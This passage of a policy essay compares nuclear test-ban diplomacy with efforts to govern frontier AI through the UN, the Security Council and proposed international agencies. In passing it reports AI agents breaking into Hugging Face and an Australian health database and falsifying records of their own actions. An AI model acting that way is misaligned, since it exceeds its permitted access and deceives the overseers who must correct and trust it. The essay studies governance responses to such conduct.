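|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission | 1954–1957 | Five powers | First formal test-ban talks |
| Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon Tests | 1958–1962 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Drafted parts of a treaty |
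| Ten-Nation Committee | 1960 | Five Western and five Soviet-bloc countries | No agreement |
| Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee | 1962–1969 | The same ten and eight nonaligned countries | Discussed full and partial bans |
| Conference of the Committee on Disarmament | 1969–1978 | 26, later 31 | Set up the Group of Scientific Experts |
| Conference on Disarmament, at first called a Committee | Since 1979 | About 40, now 65 | Negotiated the CTBT |

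The Eighteen-Nation Committee was the first to give countries outside the two alliances a real part in the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its membership and chaired it jointly, and the Assembly endorsed the arrangement. France refused to take its seat.

In April 1962 the eight nonaligned members offered a compromise on verification. Countries would rely mostly on their own monitoring stations, and a commission of scientists would look into suspicious events. Both superpowers agreed to discuss the proposal, then disagreed about whether a country could refuse to let the scientists in. By early 1963, Johnson writes, American and Soviet delegates were spending their time lobbying the nonaligned members over inspections.

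The committee did better with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Assembly had unanimously adopted an Irish proposal calling for such an agreement in 1961. American and Soviet negotiators settled the hardest parts between themselves, and other members of the committee won some changes. The Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4.

### Why three governments met in Moscow

When Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in June 1963, the stated aim was still a comprehensive ban. By then the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections had lasted months. On July 2 Khrushchev suggested leaving underground tests out of the ban, but he also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances.

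Khrushchev presided at the first meeting on July 15, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). Two days later Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, proposed working without a chairman or strict procedures. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, suggested going through the American-British and Soviet drafts article by article and leaving the preamble until last, as the US State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, records.

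This informality made it easier to drop demands. The Soviet draft had named France as an original signatory, which could have wrecked the treaty because France intended to keep testing. Khrushchev agreed to remove France once Harriman accepted that it ought to join later, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev also did not press for the non-aggression pact in that conversation, and Harriman concluded that Khrushchev would sign the treaty without it.

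Gromyko continued to raise the pact. On July 23 Harriman told him that a test ban affected every country while the pact concerned Europe, and that negotiating the pact would take a long time. He said a test ban would improve the atmosphere for other agreements, but he made no promises (the US State Department's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*). The negotiators finished the treaty two days later without a pact.

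Meanwhile, officials in Washington could adjust the text to what the Senate would accept. At a meeting on July 21, one official urged the negotiators to remove any reference to underground tests and favored letting countries withdraw with 60 to 90 days' notice, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). The final treaty requires three months' notice. Harriman also wanted to bring a senator from each party to the signing.

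The Moscow negotiations would have been harder in a committee of eighteen, where allies and critics would have watched each concession. In Moscow, the three governments that would have to stop testing needed only each other's agreement. But the success of a small private meeting also depended on its timing. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and a partial ban made inspections unnecessary. Five years of talks in Geneva had also shown each side what the other wouldn't accept, and the Western powers had already presented a draft partial ban there.

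The quick negotiations had drawbacks for other countries. The 37 countries at the Assembly had wanted any partial ban to come with a halt to underground testing, but the treaty didn't include one. France and China, which never joined, had no part in the talks. American-Chinese talks on AI might also produce a text quickly, but other countries could then only accept or reject it.

### The conference of 1991

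The three powers also gave themselves a veto over changes to the treaty. Under Article II of the PTBT, an amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. But a third of the parties can force those three to hold a conference on an amendment. Peace Magazine's *Bold New Conference for Test Ban by Amending Existing Treaty* describes how Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, noticed the clause and campaigned to use it.

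In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia and several other countries proposed extending the PTBT to underground tests. A third of the treaty's 117 parties, or 39, had to request a conference, and gathering them took about two years. The conference met at UN headquarters from January 7 to 18, 1991, and Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, presided. One hundred parties attended. They considered a new article and two protocols that would have turned the PTBT into a complete ban.

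Most of the countries present thought the amendment was the fastest way to end testing. Others argued that a simple amendment could not settle how to verify a ban on underground tests, according to *Developments since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994), a background paper by the United Nations Secretariat. Britain and the United States had made it clear that they would block the amendment, which either could have done alone.

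Supporters therefore settled for asking Alatas to continue consultations and reconvene the conference at a suitable time. The proposal passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. Britain and the United States voted against it but could not veto a procedural decision. An amendment needed 59 votes as well as the consent of the three original parties, so if the same 74 countries had supported one, only a veto could have blocked it.

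Britain said it voted no because the Conference on Disarmament was the best place to discuss testing (Hansard's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*). That argument was convenient, since the Conference worked by consensus and had made little progress on a test ban for years. But the objection about verification was serious, because the CTBT's negotiators later needed more than two years to agree on monitoring and inspections.

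Johnson thinks the conference gave Alatas and his allies leverage, because they could threaten to reconvene it if the Geneva talks stalled. This is plausible, but the end of the Cold War and the moratoria that followed probably did much more to change the nuclear powers' minds.

The CTBT is also hard to amend, since any party can block an amendment by voting against it, but it has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its monitoring and inspection rules. An AI treaty could use such a procedure to update its compute threshold.

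### A mandate and a deadline

For nearly twenty years the Assembly had passed competing resolutions on a test ban, one from Western countries and another from nonaligned ones. In 1991 the two groups agreed on a single text, though some nuclear powers still voted against it. On August 10, 1993, the Conference on Disarmament decided by consensus to negotiate a comprehensive ban. That December the Assembly supported the decision without a vote, which it had never done before on a test ban.

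The Assembly had asked for the talks for decades, but they began only when the nuclear powers were willing. It had more influence over when they ended. In December 1995 it called for a treaty to be ready to sign by its next session, in the autumn of 1996.

The negotiators needed the pressure of the General Assembly's timetable. When they reconvened in January 1996, their draft still contained about 1,200 pairs of brackets marking disputed wording. Iran and Australia each submitted a complete draft to try to help. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, produced his own on May 28. Several countries had protested when he announced it, but according to *1996*, an account of the final year by the Acronym Institute, a British research group, nobody called it premature once it appeared because they recognized the Assembly's timetable.

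After that, most of the bargaining took place in small groups, even though the forum was multilateral. The five nuclear powers met regularly by themselves, and Ramaker gathered about 15 key countries to work on the hardest questions. Johnson describes the whole negotiation as a process of resolving conflicts among fewer than 25 governments.

### India's objections

India had called for a halt to testing before anyone else, but in 1996 it became the treaty's main opponent. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons by a set date and to stop improving them by means other than test explosions. In January its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, submitted three papers proposing wording for the treaty. Negotiators accepted only one of India's proposals, which concerned what future review conferences should examine. The Western nuclear powers regarded the demand for a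 disarmament timetable as an excuse for not signing and hardly discussed it.

On June 20 Ghose said that India would not sign without such commitments, but she indicated that it would let others adopt the treaty as long as its entry into force did not depend on India. Ramaker offered a more flexible clause the same day, but Britain and Russia rejected it. His next draft, on June 28, required 44 named countries, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

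India's UN ambassador later called this "implied coercion." He argued that every country has the right to decide whether to sign a treaty, but this one could not take effect without India's agreement (the United Nations' *India Press Conference* (1996)). India remained legally free to refuse, but the clause would let other governments blame it for holding up the ban, and its leaders had good reason to expect pressure.

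India grew angrier in the final weeks. Ramaker announced on June 28 that negotiations were over, and he turned down requests from nonaligned countries to reopen the text. But the United States and China then negotiated a change to the inspection rules, which went into the final draft of August 14. The nuclear powers were responsible for both the strict entry-into-force clause and this late exception, so they share some of the blame for what happened next.

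### From Geneva to New York

India blocked adoption of the treaty in Geneva. It then stopped the negotiating committee from attaching the text to its report. Finally, India and Iran prevented the Conference from sending the Assembly even a report without the text.

Supporters found a way around all three obstacles. On August 22 Belgium asked the Conference to issue the draft as a national document, which gave it an official reference number without anyone's approval. Australia submitted the document to the General Assembly the same day. The Assembly could take up the draft immediately because it had said in December 1995 that it was ready to resume its session to endorse a test-ban treaty. "We regret that it had to be done this way," said Australia's UN ambassador, Richard Butler, in IPS's *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations* (1996).

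Opponents could still have proposed amendments in New York, and any change might have undone the bargain among the nuclear powers. But by September 9, Australia had 127 other sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's 185 members, and nobody proposed an amendment.

The Assembly adopted the treaty the next day by 158 votes to 3, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained, and 19 countries did not vote. Several of these had lost their votes because they owed the UN money, but North Korea stayed away. Pakistan voted in favor but said it would not sign until the situation in its region allowed.

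Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later," and it hasn't. Bringing the text to New York took 19 days and overcame India's veto, but the text the Assembly adopted still included the clause that required India's ratification.

### What the UN contributed

The nuclear record supports five functions for the UN, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

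- **Agenda.** Countries without nuclear weapons used the Assembly to keep a test ban under discussion when the nuclear powers had lost interest. In 1986 and 1987 it also asked governments to report nuclear explosions, and the Secretary-General began publishing the data every year. But the powers went on testing through decades of critical resolutions.
- **Shared science.** UNSCEAR produced findings on fallout that scientists from both sides of the Cold War had examined. These informed the public debate, but nobody can say how much they influenced the leaders who signed the PTBT. The effect of the Group of Scientific Experts is easier to see, in the CTBT's monitoring network.
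- **Forum.** Committees linked to the UN produced the texts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CTBT, and gave smaller countries some say in both. They worked when the major powers were ready to agree. In 1946 and early 1963 they weren't, and more meetings didn't help.
- **Legitimacy.** The vote of 1996 turned a draft that Geneva had failed to adopt into a treaty with worldwide support. Iran, which had helped to block it in August, voted for it in September and signed within weeks. India and Pakistan tested less than two years later, so the vote did not restrain every country, but both then announced moratoria.
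- **Custody of the treaty.** The UN Secretary-General keeps the CTBT's official text and receives the ratifications. The three original parties do this for the PTBT, an arrangement that solved a Cold War problem. East Germany could sign in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington, even though the other side did not recognize them as states. A neutral custodian is a modest benefit, but it means that rivals don't have to trust each other with the paperwork.

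## What the United Nations is doing about AI and what a new agency would do

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But no UN body is negotiating limits on frontier AI. The UN has a new scientific panel and a yearly discussion, and governments are trying several other forums.

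| Forum | Members | What it can do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states | Recommend rules, adopt a treaty text, set up new bodies |
| Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Impose duties on every UN member |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assess the evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discuss, but not negotiate |
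| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Its member states, by consensus | Draft rules on autonomous weapons |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Agree on anything both accept |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Issue joint political statements |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries, led by China | Help developing countries use AI |

### A panel of forty experts

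Governments promised at a UN summit in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus on the terms for the panel and for the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They review existing research on what AI can do, what it is good for and what harm it causes, but they don't tell governments which rules to adopt.

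The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Secretary-General submitted 40 nominees for the panel and the United States asked for a recorded vote. It called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

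Several delegations answered the American objection. Spain argued that countries depend on one another too much in AI for any of them to govern it alone. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, said those countries needed a fair part in shaping the rules, and it regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

The American objection to the panel makes more sense as a worry about what might follow than as a complaint about the panel's powers, because the panel can't regulate anything. The United States supported the UN's radiation committee in 1955 partly to reduce the pressure for a test ban, but the committee's first report gave critics of testing better arguments. A government that doesn't want limits on AI has some reason to fear an official account of the risks.

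The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on July 1, less than five months after its members took office. The panel's central warning was that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. In September the panel published a short brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, the panel concluded that the incident offered no assurance that people can reliably keep such agents under control.

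The UN's AI panel works quickly because governments have little involvement in it. The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, and governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, compares the two panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the AI panel some guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed this because they feared political influence.

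The AI panel's independence makes its findings easier for the United States to ignore, because no government has approved them. Governments appoint the scientists on the UN's radiation committee, so the Soviet Union and the United States could not easily disown what their own delegations had helped to write. The AI panel also has less to measure, because much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them, whereas in the 1950s any country with the right equipment could test its milk for strontium-90.

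### The Dialogue and the Assembly's votes

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with the preliminary report as its starting point. It will meet again in New York in May 2027. Two days a year is enough time for governments to state their positions but not to draft a treaty.

The Assembly's votes show more clearly where governments disagree. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports the results from late 2025.

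| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Some of the votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Talks on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel |
| Late 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel |
| Late 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France |
| February 2026 | Members of the scientific panel | 117 | 2 | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
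| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue (committee vote) | 79 | 57 | 42 | Western countries |

The United States has become more hostile to UN resolutions on military AI. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against one such resolution, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States joined them in voting no.

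A country can vote against a resolution and still share its aim. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. Their governments probably objected to the Assembly making demands about nuclear command systems, which they regard as a matter for them alone to decide.

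The vote on November 24, 2026 was more divisive, although the draft concerned two bodies that the Assembly had created by consensus. Russia proposed it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft's title expressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. The text also affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI, according to 72news.ru, a Russian news site. Brazil, India and China voted for it.

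Western countries particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology and supporting development, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. The draft also warned against letting a few companies and states monopolize AI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the news agency RIA Novosti that Western countries were using tricks to delay important decisions. Both accounts come from Russian sources, and some governments may have opposed the draft because of its sponsors, regardless of the text. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Approval would not bind anyone, but the panel would have to work with a mandate that 57 countries had opposed in committee.

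### The Security Council in September

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can impose legal duties on every country without ratification. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. It could in theory do the same for AI, for example by requiring governments to make developers prevent their models from helping terrorists build such weapons.

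On September 23, 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. It had discussed AI more broadly in 2023 and 2024. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Because an American company's AI had intruded on a foreign government, the harm was no longer only a domestic matter for the United States.

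France had invited the heads of three AI companies and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for passing on warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building up methods of verification (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

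Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the greater danger was unequal access to powerful AI, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He worried that unequal access could leave defenders weaker than attackers and most countries weaker than a few. Strict limits on who may train large models could make that inequality worse.

The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures," according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He repeated President Trump's statement that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme of control." Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that Kratsios wanted countries to pass their own laws and cooperate by sharing what works.

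China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. But much of the speech was about access to technology, with Fu defending every country's right to choose its own AI suppliers and asking for more open-source development. That would help China, whose companies release many open models and can't freely buy American chips. In 1946, the Soviet Union similarly wanted the country that was ahead to give something up first.

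Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to a separate Xinhua report. Britain and France favored stronger rules. A binding resolution has little chance because the United States could veto it and Russia might too.

Guterres returned to the Council on November 24 and asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He also asked them to work toward an international framework with independent oversight, and said companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held them to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to persuade the United States.

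### Autonomous weapons

Governments have come closer to a treaty on military AI than on any other kind. For 13 years they have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to produce a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

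72news.ru calls the same outcome a postponement until 2028. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have finally agreed to draft something but have put off the hardest decision. Three days later, Guterres was still asking them to urgently begin negotiating a binding treaty.

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block the result, as India blocked the CTBT in Geneva. Supporters could again take a text to the Assembly, where 164 countries voted for the 2025 resolution. They could also negotiate among themselves, as countries did for the 1997 landmine treaty after talks under the convention disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

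Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to regulate frontier AI, because it would govern how armies use certain systems but not which models developers train.

### Agreements outside the UN

The Trump administration is hostile to the UN's role in governing AI but is willing to deal with China. The day after Kratsios rejected global governance, Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Before the meeting, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). The two governments agreed that month to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for such reports.

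After their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump reported only a general agreement on guardrails, which is a long way from a working channel.

The closest nuclear precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained detonation of a nuclear weapon. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, governments went further and negotiated a convention, run by the IAEA, that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. Reporting is an attractive first step because it doesn't require countries to stop any of their activities.

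AI incidents are harder to report than explosions. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and a developer may not know that one has happened. OpenAI's agents found a way to falsify the records of what they had done, according to Trager (2026). A channel between governments can pass on only what companies have noticed and reported to their own government.

Britain wants to bring in more countries through the G20. The prime minister's office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 is a sensible group for this because it includes the United States, China and most of the countries that make AI chips, though Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands is represented only through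 the EU. But the G20 has no treaty, inspectors or power to enforce its statements. Unless governments turn the principles into laws, the compact will resemble the voluntary commitments that AI companies have already made.

Some governments are trying to act without waiting for the two AI powers. On October 30, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister convened a video meeting on how to oversee advanced AI, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian site. LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU let AI companies into their markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr also want these countries to prepare a common safety agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's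 *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes LaForge and Orr's article.

Access to so many customers is worth a lot to AI companies, which gives governments influence over the models these companies sell. It gives governments less influence over models that a developer uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to help developing countries build and use AI. It had 38 members when China announced it, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, expects members of its AI partnership to endorse principles that many of them had no part in writing, according to the same commentary. Countries that feel excluded from Western forums have a reason to join China's organization, but they are unlikely to negotiate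 limits on AI there because its purpose is to spread the technology.

### What kind of agency?

In the spring of 2023, Altman and his fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts." Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raises too many problems, and involves too many companies and governments, for one body to handle. It predicted a set of overlapping institutions instead.

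Nuclear governance is also divided among several bodies. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material, the CTBTO monitors for nuclear explosions, the UN's radiation committee studies health effects, and a separate group of exporting countries coordinates controls on nuclear trade. Proposals for an AI agency are easier to compare if we ask which of these jobs each proposed agency would do.

| Proposal | Main job | Who would decide | How it would reach AI companies |
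|---|---|---|---|
| An agency like the IAEA | Inspect declared activities and report violations | A board elected or chosen from nearly all countries, mostly by majority | International inspectors |
| The agency in MIRI's draft treaty | Monitor large training runs and stop dangerous ones | A governing council, with two-thirds needed for exemptions | Reports from governments, supervised access and direct monitoring |
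| Daley's joint secretariat | Monitor an agreement between the United States and China | The two governments together | Monitoring equipment and experts that both accept |
| Trager's standards body | Set safety standards and judge national regulators | The countries that choose to join | Through national regulators, with data from cloud providers and developers |

**An AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** would have broad membership, and no country could veto its decisions. The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by a simple majority. The agency can't order anyone to shut down a reactor, but if it finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, it can refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

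The IAEA is also slow to acquire new powers. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret program, the board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gave them more access. But each country had to accept it separately, and Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. If an AI agency also needed each country's consent, it would get better inspection rights first in the countries it was least concerned about.

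**The agency MIRI proposes** would have the power to halt a training run, which makes it closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA. A dangerous run may last only days, so there is a good case for letting the agency stop it before governments agree. This would be politically difficult because the United States would be giving an international body control over the most valuable projects of its most valuable companies, and the present administration won't vote for even a panel that only writes reports.

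**Trager's body** would ask for much less. Trager, who works on AI governance at Oxford, thinks the United States and China won't soon accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. A summit declaration could set up a standards organization without a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force this way in 1989, with a short paragraph in a statement, and the task force issued its first recommendations nine months later. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

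The new body's standards might forbid models that pose severe biological risks, require outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict oversight and with a way to stop the process. The body would check whether each country had written the standards into its laws, which are public, and would name those that hadn't. Members could then refuse to buy AI services from badly regulated countries or to sell them what they need to build AI. Trager's examples of these supplies include Dutch chipmaking machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and materials from Japan and Taiwan.

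This plan has two weak points. The first is that good laws don't guarantee good enforcement. The Financial Action Task Force learned this with money laundering, and since 2013 it has also judged whether a country's rules work in practice. The second is that enforcement is harder to check from outside than the laws themselves, especially when the regulated activity takes place inside a private data center.

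The other weak point is the source of the pressure. Blacklisting hurts because banks fear losing access to dollars, and the United States backed the system from the start. For AI, the United States is the country that most needs persuading. The Netherlands and South Korea could in principle threaten its chip supply, but both rely on American military protection. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. It seems more likely that the body would raise standards in smaller countries first and influence the United States and China only after one of them had decided to support it.

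Still, the plan could start soon and would be useful even if it didn't lead to a treaty. National regulators that already collect reports on training runs would make international verification easier later.

### Pay, speed and capture

Any agency that examines frontier models needs people who understand them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that senior engineers at AI companies can earn from four to more than thirty times as much as international weapons inspectors. Hiring 50 such engineers at $1 million each would cost an agency $50 million a year, over a third of the CTBTO's 2026 budget. That is small compared with American private investment in AI, which reached $286 billion in 2025, according to Perfil.

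Governments could therefore afford the staff, but they would have to exempt the agency from the UN's normal pay scales. They could also lend it experts from their own AI institutes, or automate part of the work, as the CTBTO's stations do. The body Trager proposes would need the fewest specialists because it would leave most technical work to national regulators.

Money could attract good engineers without making them independent. Four of the scientific panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Excluding everyone with industry ties would remove many of the people who know how frontier models behave. An agency with the power to stop training runs would need stricter rules than a panel that reviews published research. It could require staff to sell their shares and to wait before joining a company they have inspected.

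Governments can capture an institution too. Ukraine raised this concern about the panel's Russian member. UN agencies also compete with one another for money and mandates, and Oweke says they sometimes lobby governments or give them self-serving advice. Member states responded by confining the UN to administrative support for the panel. But the resolution did not specify how the panel should set its own procedures, because governments couldn't agree on that level of detail. Britain's representative urged the panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

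Speed may be the hardest problem. The UN took 21 months to go from promising a panel to its first report. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it fell to about a sixth in that time. The IAEA took about three and a half years to go from Eisenhower's speech to its first day of work. At the same rate, the compute needed would fall to less than a thirtieth over that period.

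An agency that had to wait for new treaties would always be regulating old models. The best arrangement is probably for governments to ratify the purpose and limits of the agency's authority once, and let a technical body change the thresholds within those limits by majority vote. The CTBT allows something similar for technical changes to its monitoring. Governments may be reluctant to accept this for AI, because lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP could bring many more companies under the rules. Letting a qualified majority of members overturn a change within a month or two would give governments some protection without letting one country block the change.

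### What is still missing

The UN is putting AI on the agenda, as it did with nuclear testing, and has begun to provide shared science. But it has no AI equivalent yet of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing how countries could monitor a nuclear test ban together. A similar group for AI could try out chip counts, training logs and secure model tests as ways to monitor AI before countries agreed on a limit.

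The UN has not become a forum for negotiating limits on frontier AI, and there is no AI treaty for it to legitimize or for the Secretary-General to hold as depositary. More meetings won't change that while the United States rejects such limits, just as meetings didn't produce a complete test ban until the main nuclear powers wanted one.

The Assembly wouldn't need American consent for the modest step of asking governments to report serious AI incidents, as it asked them to report nuclear explosions in the 1980s. Governments could use the common definition that Bengio asked for. Some would ignore the request, as they could with nuclear tests. But a country with seismometers could report another country's explosion, whereas an AI incident that stays inside a company's own computers may leave outsiders nothing to report.

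## Bringing rivals in, putting the treaty into force and answering violations

Governments can ask one another for incident reports without ratifying anything, but a binding limit on AI would need ratifications. Its drafters would have to decide which countries must ratify before it takes effect. The PTBT needed three ratifications and took effect 66 days after it was signed. The CTBT needs ratifications from 44 specific countries and, after thirty years, is still not in force because it lacks nine of them.

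### How Kennedy won the Senate

In 1963, the treaty's approval was in doubt in the US Senate, where 34 opponents could have stopped it. Kennedy sent the treaty to the Senate three days after the signing. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he argued that it banned only tests that "we ourselves can police." He also cited a government study that found American and Soviet tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. If years of open testing had not changed the balance, a few secret Soviet tests were unlikely to.

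Opponents had serious military arguments. They wanted atmospheric tests to find out whether American missile silos would survive a nearby explosion and to develop missile defenses. They also thought the treaty favored the Soviet Union, which was ahead in very large bombs. Edward Teller told senators that the treaty might be a step toward war.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, set four conditions for supporting the treaty: a vigorous program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted all four. The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders suggested that he put them in writing, and he did so on September 10 in a *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). The letter added four other assurances, including one that the treaty did not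 limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, which Eisenhower had asked Kennedy to make clear.

Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, expected the letter to calm senators who feared the ban would help Russia, according to The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper. The treaty passed with 14 more votes than it needed. The letter was not the only reason, since polls already showed more than 60 percent of Americans supported the treaty, but it answered the complaint that a test ban would leave the United States as unprepared as it had been in 1961.

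Kennedy won Senate votes for the partial test-ban treaty by committing the government to the underground testing that a later treaty was supposed to end. A president seeking votes for an AI treaty would probably face similar demands, such as keeping chips and engineers ready in case China broke the agreement. That could be riskier than it was in 1963, because a country with idle data centers could start a forbidden training run within days.

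Kennedy and Khrushchev had less success with France and China, which stayed outside the treaty. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, suggested that Washington try to persuade France to join and that Moscow try to persuade China. Khrushchev replied, "That's your problem." Kennedy and the British prime minister offered to help the French nuclear program if France joined, but France refused. Chinese experts told their government that the three powers had already done enough atmospheric testing and could continue underground. China denounced the treaty as a fraud. Neither country could delay the treaty, because it didn't need their ratification.

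### Why the CTBT needs 44 ratifications

The CTBT enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratifies it. Johnson (2018) explains in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* that negotiators included every country that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on June 18, 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in the IAEA's lists of countries with power or research reactors. The Conference had admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea, on June 17.

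The rule made technical sense because a country with a reactor has some of the knowledge and equipment for a bomb. It also covered India, Pakistan and Israel without singling them out. Johnson names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as its loudest advocates. Presumably, Pakistan didn't want to give up testing before India did, or Egypt before Israel, and the established nuclear powers didn't want to stop while newcomers could continue.

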